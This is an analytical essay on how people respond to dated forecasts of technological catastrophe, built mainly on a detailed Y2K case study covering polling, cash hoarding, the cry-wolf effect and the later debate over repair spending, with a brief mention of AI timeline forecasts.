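# How People Respond to Dated Forecasts of Technological Catastrophe, and What That Suggests for AI

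## What a dated forecast is and the four ways people may respond

A dated forecast is a statement that a harmful event will or may happen on a named day or by a named year. Engineers warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Newspapers told readers that a computer virus would strike on 6 March 1992, and some AI researchers have warned that superintelligent AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work, may arrive by 2027. A forecast's window is the period in which the event is supposed to happen, which can be as short as an hour or as long as a century. If the event doesn't happen within the window, the forecaster has a missed date.

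Most warnings, such as a doctor's warning that cigarettes cause cancer or an engineer's report of a weak levee, carry no date. Adding a date changes what other people can do with a warning, most obviously by letting them check it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasting tournaments, and his co-author Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* that "a forecast without a time frame is absurd" (reprinted in Econlib, 2015). They argued that people make such forecasts all the time because speaker and audience share a rough sense of the timing, but that years later this sense has faded and nobody can agree on whether the forecast failed. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock argued that prominent pundits have learned to sound bold while leaving out the conditions, time frame and likelihood of what they predict.

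A date is not quite enough to make a forecast checkable, though. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *ShakeAlert* (2018), requires an earthquake prediction to state the date and time, the location and the magnitude. The USGS says self-styled predictors claim success whenever an earthquake remotely fits their prediction, even if one of those three details was wildly off. Any forecast that gives a year but leaves the event vague has the same problem.

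A date also gives the press a day to cover. Editors can run a countdown and send a crew to the spot, which they cannot do for an undated danger such as a weak levee. Once the date passes, people can tell almost immediately whether the forecast was right, and those who made it have to explain themselves. An undated warning can go unfulfilled for decades without anyone being able to call it wrong.

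### Where the date comes from

Some dates come from a known mechanism. Programs that stored the year as two digits were always going to reach 00 at midnight on 31 December 1999, and some viruses contain code that triggers them on a set date. In these cases forecasters know the day but not how much will break.

Other dates come from a calculation or a model. USGS scientists calculate the probability that a significant earthquake will strike an area within a certain number of years, and they say plainly that no scientist has ever predicted a major one. They do mention a Chinese forecast from several decades ago, based on small tremors and odd animal behaviour, which led many people to sleep outdoors and so survive the destructive earthquake that followed. The next large earthquake in China had no precursors, and thousands died. A date from a model comes with a range of uncertainty that is easily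 lost in retelling. A median forecast of 2030 means that the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then, but people soon repeat it as "in 2030".

A prophecy's date comes from revelation or from arithmetic on a sacred text. Believers may be completely confident in it, and outsiders have no data to argue over before the date arrives.

Audiences often mistake a policy target for a forecast. For example, a scientific panel may find that emissions must fall by a certain amount before a given year to keep warming under a limit, and after a few headlines, people take that year to be the date of the catastrophe. The chance of meeting the target runs out that year, but the harm may build up over decades before and after it. Campaigners encourage this mistake when they use deadline framing, which presents a risk by stressing how little time is left.

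### Four responses

Preparation is action that reduces the harm the event would do, such as a hospital setting the clocks on its equipment forward to see what fails. Hoarding is when households buy or withdraw more than they normally would because of a warning. For example, a family might fill the garage with bottled water and take out two months' cash. Complacency is taking no precaution despite having heard and understood the warning, like a driver who knows what seat belts do but doesn't wear one. Backlash is anger or ridicule aimed at those who gave the warning, or opposition to the measures they asked for. An example is a columnist calling seismologists frauds the morning after a predicted earthquake doesn't happen.

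The four responses can overlap, and one town can show all of them in the same week. A household that stores three days' water on official advice is both preparing and, by the definition above, hoarding, so the word "hoarding" should not imply a judgment about whether the purchase was sensible. Complacency likewise includes both people who weighed the warning and reasonably disbelieved it and people who never got round to acting.

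### When nothing happens

The best-known idea about missed dates is the false-alarm effect, in which earlier warnings that came to nothing reduce trust or protective action. It is also called the cry-wolf effect, and Major and Atwood use the two terms interchangeably in *Understanding the influence of the "cry wolf hypothesis" and "false alarm effect"*. It predicts some backlash after a false alarm and complacency at the next warning. Part of the mechanism is embarrassment, since people who acted on a false alarm can feel foolish for having believed it and regard their effort as wasted, according to Mackie (2023) in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing for the Warning Research Centre at University College London that draws on the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf*.

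Mackie does not think the loss is automatic. She distinguishes one false alarm from a series of them, and says that if people understand why an alarm was false, their response to the next warning usually does not drop. She compares a properly constructed warning to fire insurance, which nobody calls a mistake because the house is still standing. The comparison works for a warning that came with a probability, but much less well for a flat prediction that a disaster would happen on a particular date.

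Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested that difference in a laboratory. Students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. They knew that the chance of loss varied by round and averaged 50%. Some saw the actual probability each time, some saw only advice ("take the cost" or "take the risk"), some saw both and some saw neither. In the version closest to a disaster warning, the fixed cost was 75 tokens, so the best habit was to take the risk, and the forecast was useful for identifying rounds where the chance of loss was above 75%. Probabilities did better than flat advice at getting players to abandon the habit when they should. Flat advice also suffered more from the cry-wolf effect, which Bolton and Katok attributed to its false certainty. Showing both captured most of the gains of each. Explaining in advance how the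 advice had been worked out helped little, which fits somewhat poorly with Mackie's confidence in explanation, although she means an explanation given after the alarm has failed. A lost round cost a player ten cents and was one of 100, whereas a forecast of catastrophe usually concerns a single outcome with enormous stakes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about wording than about how large the effect would be outside the laboratory. Researchers have measured the cry-wolf effect in real warnings mainly for tornadoes and hurricanes.

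### Forecasts that alter the outcome

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that helps bring about what it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton contrasted it with predictions about Halley's comet, which returns on schedule whatever astronomers say. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he invented a sound bank, the Last National, that is rumoured in 1932 to be insolvent. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) sets out the sequence. One depositor believes the rumour and withdraws money. A second sees the withdrawal, finds the rumour more credible and withdraws too, and so on until the bank fails. Biggs adds that the people involved must misread the cause, a condition Merton left implicit. The depositors think they got out of a failing bank, but their own withdrawals made it fail.

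Hoarding before a named day can make a forecast of shortages come true. If enough households stock up because they expect empty shelves, they empty the shelves and then feel vindicated. A date makes this worse because it leads people to stock up at the same time.

Merton discussed the reverse case only in a footnote. He called it the suicidal prophecy, though it is now more often called a self-defeating forecast, in which the warning changes behaviour so much that the event does not occur. For example, programmers who believe that a system will fail at midnight repair it, and it keeps working. People can misread the cause here too. In the preparedness paradox, successful preparation prevents the harm and so makes the warning look mistaken. Juliette Kayyem, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, gave the Year 2000 bug as the best example of this in WJCT's interview transcript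 *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022).

Her other examples suggest that people can sometimes tell whether precautions were needed. The Onagawa nuclear plant in Japan was closer to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima, and the same tsunami hit it. It shut down safely because its staff had planned for that kind of failure. Fukushima's meltdown made it hard to call Onagawa's precautions an overreaction. The paradox arises when everyone prepared, or when nobody can say who did not.

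Researchers disagree about whether voters undervalue disaster preparedness. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US disaster spending with election returns. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, although by their estimate a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, based on a 2022 article by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that voters do want preparedness and that legislators misjudge them. Both could be right. People can see relief being delivered but not the damage that preparedness prevented, so voters may value preparedness and still fail to credit anyone for it.

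### Attention and distance in time

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) uses an idea from communications engineering to explain why some risks that experts rate as minor set off enormous reactions. News of a risk passes through a chain of "stations", including scientists, agencies, journalists, activists and friends. Each station filters the message, attaches its own meaning and sends on a new version. People are more likely to believe a claim when several sources repeat it. The public's response then has its own effects, such as lost sales, protests or new rules, and news of these can draw more public attention, which leads to more coverage. The radioactivity released in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone, yet reactors worldwide ran less and opposition to nuclear power grew. The chain can also weaken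 the message. The paper's examples are radon in houses and driving without seat belts, both serious, well documented and mostly ignored.

The framework therefore fits both hoarding and complacency, which is a weakness because it cannot be used to predict which will occur. Kasperson and colleagues called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict anything. *Social amplification of risk*, a later analysis of 128 hazard events, gives it some support, finding that media coverage and public perception substantially shaped the social and economic damage in ways that appeared to follow from the characteristics of the risks. With a dated forecast, the additional factor is presumably timing, because every station has the same date in mind. According to *Public response to Y2K* (2003), newspaper predictions about the Year 2000 bug ranged from a day or two of trouble at the bank to failures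 of power, telephones and food distribution, so a reader could find support for almost any response.

Construal level theory, from psychology, proposes that people picture distant events through a few abstract features and near ones in concrete detail (Trope and Liberman, *Temporal Construal*). For example, people think of a wedding as a celebration of love when it is a year away, but think about shoes and taxis the day before. If so, people should agree in principle with a forecast of catastrophe in thirty years, but start preparing, for example by buying batteries, if the forecast is for next month.

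The idea is appealing, but the evidence for it has become thin. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, ran a replication with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. About 2,900 of them took the test of distance in time, which measured whether people thought of actions in terms of purposes or concrete steps. The gap between the near and distant groups was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original 1998 study. The replication did not measure whether people act differently on near and distant dates, and they may well do so for more ordinary reasons, such as having other things to do first. But the theory is a weak basis for expecting that a nearer date will, by itself, make people prepare.

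### How much trust should a missed date cost?

Take a listener who gives a source a 50% chance of being well informed. A well-informed source states the true probability of the event. With no informed source, the listener puts the event at 10%. The source says 80%, the day comes, and nothing happens. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, gives the listener's new level of trust:

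- Chance that the source was informed and nothing happened: 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10.
- Chance that the source was uninformed and nothing happened: 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45.
- Chance that nothing happened, either way: 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55.
- Trust after the missed date: 0.10 / 0.55, or about 18%.

If the source had said 20%, the informed branch would be 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40, the total would be 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85, and trust would fall only to 0.40 / 0.85, or about 47%. With these numbers, thirteen missed forecasts of 20% about separate events would reduce trust about as much as one missed forecast of 80%. If the source had said the event was certain, trust would fall to zero.

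If the source said 80% and people then prepared, cutting the chance to 10%, the probability that the source is informed and the day is quiet becomes 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45. The total probability of a quiet day is 0.90, so trust stays at 50%. The quiet day is not evidence either way because it was equally likely with an informed or an uninformed source. Most listeners will not know whether the preparation worked, and one who gives it a 50% chance ends with about 38% trust. Two people can therefore see the same uneventful midnight and end with 18% and 50% trust because they disagree about whether the repairs worked.

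A listener who trusts a source less need not ignore its next warning. If trust in the source has fallen to 18% and it again forecasts an 80% chance, this time of a new event, the listener should put the chance at 0.18 × 0.80 + 0.82 × 0.10, or roughly 23%, compared with 45% the first time. That is still high enough to justify a precaution that takes little money or effort.

The calculation leaves out sources who know the true odds and exaggerate them to get people to act, events that only partly happen, and the embarrassment Mackie describes. People also revise their beliefs less neatly than it assumes. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee had laboratory subjects put a price on warning signals of varying reliability. The subjects paid less for less reliable signals, but they did not lower their price as much as they should have, and poor skill at Bayesian updating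 did not fully explain why.

### Questions for each case

The same questions apply to a rolled-over clock, a prophet's calendar and a model of AI progress.

1. Who set the date, and did it come from a mechanism, a model, a prophecy or a policy target?
2. Did the forecaster state a probability? Words are a poor substitute. In 1951 US intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", and when one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, the answers ran from 20% to 80%.
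3. Could action remove the harm, or only soften it?
4. What did people actually do, as opposed to what they told pollsters they would do?
5. What happened to the next warning, from the same source or about the same danger?

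## Year 2000 bug: what households did before the date

For decades programmers saved storage by writing years with two digits, so that 1975 became 75. This was harmless until the century ended, when a program might take "00" to mean 1900. To work out the interest on a loan made in 1998, such a program would subtract 98 from 0 and get minus 98 years. It might then print an absurd bill, reject the account or stop. People called this the Year 2000 bug, the millennium bug or Y2K.

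The date was known, but nobody knew how many faulty systems would still be running at midnight, or whether one failure would set off others. Governments and companies spent about $100 billion in the United States and $450 billion worldwide on checks and repairs, according to press estimates collected in Donald MacGregor's chapter *Public response to Y2K*. In *Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) argues that much of this money was wasted.

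The public received mixed warnings. In *Senate Hearing 106-88* (1999), a member of the US Senate's special committee on the Year 2000 problem warned that many organisations critical to Americans' safety were not fully engaged in fixing it, but added that the committee had no data pointing to a nationwide collapse. The National Science Foundation (1999), in the summary of a grant for research on the public's reaction, wrote that technical experts generally expected minor problems or none but could not rule out worse. It reasoned that newspaper readers could only conclude that nobody fully understood the problem.

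Through 1999, government agencies, utilities and banks ran campaigns telling the public that repairs were going well. Some officials also advised people to stock up on water and other supplies, as they would for a bad storm. Polls suggest that many households believed both messages.

### Worry fell as people heard more

Gallup (1999) polled Americans five times between December 1998 and December 1999 for the National Science Foundation and *USA Today*, telephoning a new sample of about a thousand adults each time. The table gives the main results in percent. A dash means Gallup did not report the question for that month.

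| | Dec 1998 | Mar 1999 | Aug 1999 | Nov 1999 | Dec 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard "a great deal" about the bug | 39 | 56 | 64 | 70 | 67 |
| Expected major problems | 34 | 21 | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Very or somewhat concerned | 56 | – | 36 | – | 29 |
| Thought banking systems likely to fail | 63 | 55 | 48 | 38 | 34 |
| Thought food distribution likely to fail | 37 | 40 | 35 | 32 | 25 |
| Would stockpile food and water | 26 | 39 | 36 | 40 | 42 |
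| Would withdraw a large amount of cash | 31 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 21 |
| Would withdraw all their money | 16 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Would buy a generator or wood stove | 17 | 24 | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Would avoid flying | 47 | 54 | 43 | 55 | 51 |

Alarm fell as the date approached (first three rows). Most of the drop came by August 1999, four months before the date, and alarm did not rebound in the last weeks. The share of people who thought any problems would last for months or more also fell, from 49% in December 1998 to 24% in November 1999. Few people ever expected major problems for themselves, and their share fell from 14% at the start of the series to 3% at the end.

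People became more confident about some organisations but not others. Between December 1998 and August 1999, the share confident that large American companies would be ready rose from 82% to 91%, and the share confident in the federal government rose from 68% to 81%. Confidence in the governments of poorer countries barely changed, from 18% to 19%. When the Senate committee called the international picture "more disturbing" than the domestic one, Gallup observed that the public already agreed. This looks more like people responding to what they heard about particular organisations than a general loss of interest.

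CBS News (1999), by contrast, found in January 1999 that half the public thought the bug would be fixed by the new year, but in July just over half thought it would not be. The two series can both be right, because people who doubt that every computer will be ready can still expect only minor trouble, and 71% expected only minor trouble in Gallup's August poll. But it would be wrong to say that Americans simply grew more confident in the repairs.

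### What people said they would do

In the table, household plans to prepare don't follow the same pattern as worry. Plans to stockpile food and water rose from 26% to 42% over the year, while plans to take out a large amount of cash fell from 31% to 21%. Nearly all of the rise in stockpiling came between December 1998 and March 1999, when awareness of the bug also jumped. Stockpiling plans then appear to have stayed level while worry kept falling. Gallup put these questions to only about 500 people per poll, so the three-point difference between March and December could easily be chance.

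Heavier preparations peaked early and then faded. Interest in generators and wood stoves was highest in March, and the bank Wells Fargo noticed an unusual surge of withdrawals that spring. In late April, a feed store owner in Montpelier, Idaho, who sold survivalists several years' supply of dried beans, told a reporter that sales were slumping because "all of the news has been good", according to Deseret News' *Who was responsible for Y2K hype and panic*. This is thin evidence of what households did, but it agrees with the polls.

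All these numbers depend heavily on how the pollster asked. Gallup read half of its sample a list of precautions and asked about each. It asked the other half to say in their own words what they planned to do. In December 1999, 42% of the first group said they would stockpile food and water or had already done so. In the second group, 20% mentioned food, 20% mentioned water, and 51% said they would take no steps. The gap was larger for flying. In the first group, 51% said they would avoid planes around the new year, while 1% of the second group mentioned it.

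In November Gallup judged the open, unprompted question the better guide to what people would do. A CBS News poll after the date mostly supports this. About a quarter of Americans said they had stocked up on food or water, close to the unprompted figure and far below the prompted one, and 61% said they had done nothing. The open question still seems to have overstated preparation a little, since 46% had named at least one step in answer to it.

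Prompted questions may pick up preparations that people would not otherwise mention. Oregon State University researchers polled 420 Oregonians and found that only 2% expected major problems, while 42% had made some preparation and 36% planned to do nothing. Sally Francis, one of the researchers, said that further questioning often revealed people who were buying extra batteries and candles and planning to fill the bathtub. Someone who buys candles every winter may not count them as preparation for a computer fault. Francis was stocking up on a month or two of prescription drugs and had decided not to fly on 1 January.

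Gallup called the half with no plans "strong proof of Americans' complacency". They were complacent, but by then four-fifths or more of the public had confidence in the readiness of government and big business, and people who believe that professionals are fixing a problem have a reason not to prepare for it themselves. *Rejection of crisis information* (2009), a study of one southern state two months before the date, found similar apathy and attributed it to people seeing no risk to themselves.

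Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000) reports that 59% of 622 adults polled on 28 December 1999 called the warnings a necessary precaution, while 38% called them an unnecessary overreaction. Only 36% said they were likely to change their own behaviour or take special precautions, and 11% said very likely. So at least a fifth of the public approved of the warnings without planning to act on them. People can approve of a warning even when they think it is mainly for someone else, such as a power company.

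The share of Americans who still took the risk of major problems seriously in the last days of 1999 depends on the question asked. In the same poll, 37% said major problems in the United States were very or somewhat likely "as a direct or indirect result" of the bug. Ten days earlier, when Gallup had asked people to choose between major problems, minor problems and none, 7% had chosen major. It is unlikely that nearly a third of the country changed its mind over Christmas, and the new question could also include people who thought a disaster possible without expecting one. The fall from 34% to 7% is still real, because Gallup kept the wording of that question the same throughout.

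### How much cash left the banks

A forecast of trouble could most easily cause that trouble at banks, much as in Merton's invented bank. Banks keep only a small part of their deposits as cash, so the machines could run out if enough customers withdrew a few hundred dollars in the same fortnight. John Koskinen, the White House adviser on the bug, feared that withdrawals could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy", according to *Most doubt Y2K crisis, but many prepare*, a Scripps Howard news story. Owens, a man quoted in the story, would have bet money against the end of the world, but he still planned to buy $100 worth of bottled water and canned goods because he was "a little bit concerned about panic setting in with the public".

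The authorities tried to prevent this by making it clear that cash would not run out. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, ordered notes worth $267 billion in the year before the rollover. The Federal Reserve (1999) announced in August that it expected to have well over $200 billion in its vaults by the end of the year, more than enough to replace the roughly $170 billion then circulating inside the United States. One of its governors, Edward Kelley, said that it did not expect extraordinary demand. It wanted people to be confident that they could get cash, so that they would have less reason to withdraw it.

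Banks informed their customers about the bug directly. Gallup surveyed account holders for the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits, in March 1999 and then continuously through the autumn. The share who had received information about the bug from their bank rose from 24% in March to 70% by mid-December. Over the same period, the share who would definitely or probably keep extra cash on hand fell from 62% to 44%, according to Gallup's *Attitudes and Prospective Behavior of Banking Consumers Concerning Y2K* (1999). The questions were similar in the two periods but not identical. The share who thought they were likely to lose access to their money for a time fell from 45% to 19%.

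Answers about cash also depended on how the question was worded. In December, 44% said they would keep "some extra cash", 21% said they would withdraw a "large amount", and 9% mentioned having more cash on hand without being prompted.

Of those who planned to hold extra cash, about half planned on less than $500 and about a fifth on $1,000 or more. The average was about $700, using the midpoint of each range Gallup offered. If each answer stands for one household, and there were about 100 million households, 44% of them would have withdrawn around $30 billion. The sums were modest and sensible for each family, but the total would have exceeded the record $21.4 billion of surplus cash that US banks had built up in their vaults by late December. The Federal Reserve's stock of cash therefore mattered even though hardly anyone planned to empty an account.

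Data on currency in circulation seem at first to show that people hoarded a great deal of cash before 2000. Lambert and Stanton report in *Opportunities and Challenges of the U.S. Dollar as an Increasingly Global Currency* that the total rose from $492.2 billion in December 1998 to $601.2 billion in December 1999. That 22% rise compares with an average of 8% a year since 1980, and it put the total about $70 billion above what the usual growth would have produced. The total then fell to $535.4 billion in the first quarter of 2000 as notes flowed back.

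But this measure includes notes in commercial banks' vaults, and banks were stocking up too. Deseret News (2000) reported that the Federal Reserve sent banks and credit unions about $80 billion in the last quarter of 1999, compared with $23 billion a year earlier, and that most of the Y2K money never left bank vaults. If so, less than half of the extra $57 billion, or under $29 billion, reached the public, and some of that would have been for Christmas shopping. Another $70 billion that the Federal Reserve had earmarked never left its branches. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, complained that the central bank had made the cash too hard for banks to get, but few customers ended up wanting it.

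Foreign demand accounts for part of the rest. Lambert and Stanton's charts show net shipments of dollars abroad of about $27 billion in 1999, up from $17 billion in 1998, and only about $1 billion in 2000, when the extra notes returned. They estimate that foreigners held roughly a third of the 1999 increase, about the same share as in the much smaller increase the year before, so Americans and foreigners both seem to have added more than usual. These estimates are imprecise, because estimates of the share of all dollars held abroad ranged from a half to two-thirds, a gap larger in dollars than all of the extra demand.

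Bankers saw little sign of a run. Bank of America's withdrawals were up about 10% in the week before Christmas, at the top of the normal seasonal range, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As Y2K Fears Subside, So Do Cash Demands* (1999). The article appeared six days before the date, which was early to conclude that people were not hoarding cash, because more than half of those in Gallup's survey who planned a single withdrawal meant to make it in the last two weeks of December. Later reports were nonetheless consistent with the article. Banks also helped keep things calm by discouraging large withdrawals. An executive at U.S. Bancorp said that when customers asked for a large sum, "the first thing we do is try to talk them out of it", and branch managers steered some of them to cashier's cheques or safe-deposit boxes.

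### Did reassurance lower fear and leave cheap precautions alone?

A fair amount of evidence suggests that information from companies and agencies reduced worry during 1999. Worry fell during the months when they were campaigning and levelled off when the flow of information did. Between mid-November and mid-December, the share of people who had heard from their bank stayed at 70%, and plans to withdraw cash changed little. Support fell for precautions that were expensive or could go badly wrong, such as emptying a bank account. Support for storing food and water held, and as Francis pointed out, people can still use those supplies if there is no emergency.

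In *Time will tell* (2004), the psychologists Margôt Kuttschreuter and Jan Gutteling reported two surveys of the Dutch public, one ten months before the date and the other a few weeks before it. By the second survey, people saw less risk, thought that they and society were better able to limit the damage, and felt less need for information. Kuttschreuter and Gutteling had set out four ways people might react psychologically as a threat approaches. They concluded that the results best matched the pattern they called "danger control and reassuring information", in which people become calmer because they believe someone is dealing with the danger.

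Their other studies suggest that different people needed different things from the reassurance. *Experience-based processing of risk information* (Kuttschreuter and Gutteling, 2004) reports on a questionnaire that 286 Dutch people completed in the spring of 1999. Most were not very worried and had taken few precautions. Average computer users were the most worried. They rated the problem as more likely than either non-users or experts did, and they had little faith in their own ability to do anything about it. They may have known enough about computers to see the danger but too little to judge it. The CBS poll of July 1999 loosely fits this, as 56% of Americans with access to a computer thought the problem would not be fixed in time, against 40% of those without. *The role of expertise in risk communication* (Gutteling and Kuttschreuter, 2002) compared 253 members of the Dutch public with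 91 computer experts and found the public more worried, although neither group saw the bug as a major threat.

Two people who worked on the problem distrusted official reassurance. Peter Sandman, an adviser on how to talk to the public about risk, warned before the date that people become more alarmed when officials sound soothing. He said officials should sound concerned and offer several levels of precaution to choose from. The polls don't show that reassurance increased alarm, at least in the aggregate. Sandman also argued that over-reassured people turn furious at even a small failure, but too few people experienced any failure to test this properly. Stuart Umpleby, who studied the bug at George Washington University, thought officials were too afraid of public panic and that their optimistic reports undercut those who were urging people to prepare. If they did so on a large scale, stockpiling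 plans should have fallen as reassurance spread. The plans held steady, but perhaps they would have risen without the reassurance, and there is no way to tell from these polls.

A more serious problem with this reading is that people may have kept their plans to stockpile food because they still feared shortages, rather than because food was cheap. Bank customers received letters about their banks, but nobody ran a comparable campaign about supermarkets. In Gallup's series, the share expecting banking failures fell by 29 points over the year, while the share expecting food distribution to fail fell by 12, mostly after August. In the Wisconsin Survey (1999), the share of residents very concerned about bank failures dropped from 37% to 23% between April and October, while concern about food shortages did not change. The data distinguish the two explanations only between November and December,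 when fear for the food supply fell from 32% to 25% and stockpiling plans did not fall with it. This is weak evidence, since it rests on one month's change in half-samples of 500.

By December, a yes to Gallup's stockpiling question could mean that people had already bought the food or that they still planned to. A family that stocked up out of fear in March and stopped worrying by June would still answer yes, so the share answering yes would not necessarily fall as worry did.

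All of these surveys are cross-sectional. The pollsters interviewed different people each time, so the results track the national average but not any individual. The same cautious quarter of households may have prepared all along while everyone else calmed down. Or frightened people may have dropped their plans after a letter from the bank, while calm people began stockpiling because a neighbour had. Gallup's percentages could look the same in both cases, but only in the second would reassurance have changed what anyone did. The polls also cannot separate the effect of the campaigns from the effects of boredom or of the repairs, which really were advancing. Francis suspected that people had become jaded after seeing the subject in the news day after day.

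In December 1999, 42% of Americans told Gallup they had stockpiled or would, but only 29% were even somewhat concerned. If people answered the prompted question about stockpiling honestly, at least 13% had stockpiled or planned to without being concerned. A year earlier, 26% were stockpiling and 56% were concerned, so all the stockpilers could have been concerned. The same is true if the 42% is replaced with the quarter who told CBS afterwards that they had stockpiled. The best evidence that people took precautions without being worried therefore depends on Gallup's prompted question, the less reliable of its two.

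Researchers in Oregon tried to measure how individuals' sense of the risk changed during 1999. The National Science Foundation funded a series of surveys, and interviewers called a national sample in the autumn and again in December. The Oregon Survey Research Laboratory's *Y2K Perceptions Survey, December 1999* (1999) includes items on whether people's concern had gone up or down over the past nine months, whether it is better to over-prepare than to be sorry, and whether somebody invented the whole problem to make money. Asking people to remember their earlier worry is easier than following them for a year, but a person who feels calm in December may well forget having been frightened in March. Memories of precautions are no more reliable. When YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over many years later, 7% remembered their family stockpiling supplies.

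## Year 2000 bug: the dispute over whether the warning had been right

Very little broke on 1 January 2000. In a CBS News poll of Americans taken just after the date, 1% reported any problem connected with the bug. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, listed faults from dozens of countries, many of them taken from news services. The committee could not verify each fault or be sure that the bug had caused it.

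Most of the failures were trivial. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down after reading the date as 1 January 1900, and a register office in England put 1900 on birth certificates. A few were more serious. A ground station for American intelligence satellites failed, a fault at a Ukrainian nuclear plant cut its output by 45%, and a boiler pump failure left 8,900 people in Russia's far east without heating. The repairs caused some of the trouble. A software update for the new year put so many errors into the government listings in Milwaukee's telephone directory that the publisher agreed to reprint them.

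Depositors did not empty the banks, though the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under United Nations auspices with World Bank money, knew of at least one bank that ran out of cash and closed for a day.

### From relief to ridicule

At first most people credited the programmers. In the CBS poll, 63% attributed the quiet to the time and effort put into repairs, while 32% said the problems had not been serious to begin with. When reporters asked Bruce McConnell, who ran the Cooperation Center, whether the warnings had been hype, he said it was "too early to make that call", according to Nextgov's *Was Y2K doom-and-gloom hype?* (1999).

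The ridicule started almost at once. On 3 January *Scientific American* asked its readers for their experiences, and Hall published some of the replies in *The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's*. A man in Winnipeg was glad that "this scam is finally over". A man in Memphis pointed out that the people who sold the repairs could not lose, because they could call a quiet night proof that the money had worked and a disaster proof that everyone should have spent more. TV Insider's *Y2K, 25 Years Later* quotes a newspaper writer who described "7,000 television reporters trying to think of something to say".

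By mid-February the Cooperation Center was complaining that the main problem for national coordinators was being second-guessed by people who had not done the work. Umpleby had expected academics to take up the subject in January 2000. Instead the press and the public lost interest, organisations began to disband their teams, and he feared scholars might never study what had happened.

### Quiggin's case that most of the money was wasted

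Quiggin argued in the Australian press during 1999 that people were exaggerating the danger, and he returned to the subject in 2005. Official estimates put Australia's spending at A$12 billion, and he put the world's at up to US$500 billion. He suspected that the Australian total was too high, since the federal government's programme, which was more systematic than most, cost only about A$544 million. The world total is just as doubtful. John Koskinen, the White House coordinator, thought $200 billion was closer, in an interview with the Office of International Information Programs, *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000).

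Quiggin accepted that repairs had prevented some minor problems. He thought organisations should have worked hard on the few systems that must never stop, such as an aircraft's navigation computer, and repaired almost everything else only if it broke, an approach known as fix on failure.

Quiggin's main evidence came from countries that started late. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999. Its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was, and Italian engineers worked only on critical systems. Taskforce 2000, a British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Europe was clearly working normally before midnight reached New York. One official explanation was that such countries had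 less technology that could fail. Quiggin accepted that this might be true of very poor countries but called it absurd for Italy. He added that if old mainframes and old code were the danger, the less advanced countries should have had the worst problems.

Quiggin saw similar evidence among small firms in the rich countries. Surveys had found many of America's 23 million small businesses unready, yet few reported trouble in January. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Koskinen chaired, replied that firms tend not to report faults that they fix quickly. It cited surveys from before the date in which over 70% of companies said they had already had Year 2000 glitches, almost none of which the public had heard about. The Council noted that some people took this as a sign of how common the fault was. Quiggin took it to mean that most small firms had waited for faults to appear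 and then fixed them successfully. The figure is evidence against the claim that the bug was a myth, and it suggests that companies could absorb these faults one at a time. It is weaker evidence of how they would have managed if the faults had all arrived in the same week.

Quiggin also argued that 1999 had been a trial run for 2000. Forecasters had predicted failures on 1 January 1999 and 9 September 1999, because programmers might have used a string of nines as a special code, but both days passed quietly. Many organisations had also started their 2000 financial year during 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of all failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures, even if all repairs had stopped.

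That goes a little too far. If serious failures occur independently, a year with none is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an expected number of about three. Doubling that allows five or six in 2000. The systems that had to handle the new year early were also the ones that programmers had most reason to repair early, so their good record is weaker evidence about the rest. Still, five or six serious failures would have been disruptive but would not have ended civilisation, and people could have calculated this before the date.

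Quiggin argued that managers' incentives to avoid blame explained the spending. A manager who argued for "fix on failure", repairing systems only when they broke, would gain little if it saved money and might face a lawsuit if anything went wrong. A manager who repaired everything ran almost no risk, because people could always credit the repairs if nothing failed. The doomsayers also let anyone who wanted comprehensive repairs pose as the sensible middle between survivalists and sceptics. Afterwards nobody went to court over excessive spending. Koskinen disagreed with Quiggin about the money but described the same incentive. After a failure in January, he said, no company could have got away with answering "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right."

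### What the repair teams had found

The case for the repairs rests on faults that programmers found before the date. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reports that the Ministry of Defence identified more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical to its work. The review says that 35% needed fixing and 18% needed major work. The ministry spent about £150 million. The tax authority, the Inland Revenue, spent £30 million, and the review estimated that dealing with a failure of its main collection systems could have cost up to ten times as much. In the United States, Koskinen said that Los Angeles County had checked thousands of systems and estimated that about 60% would have stopped.

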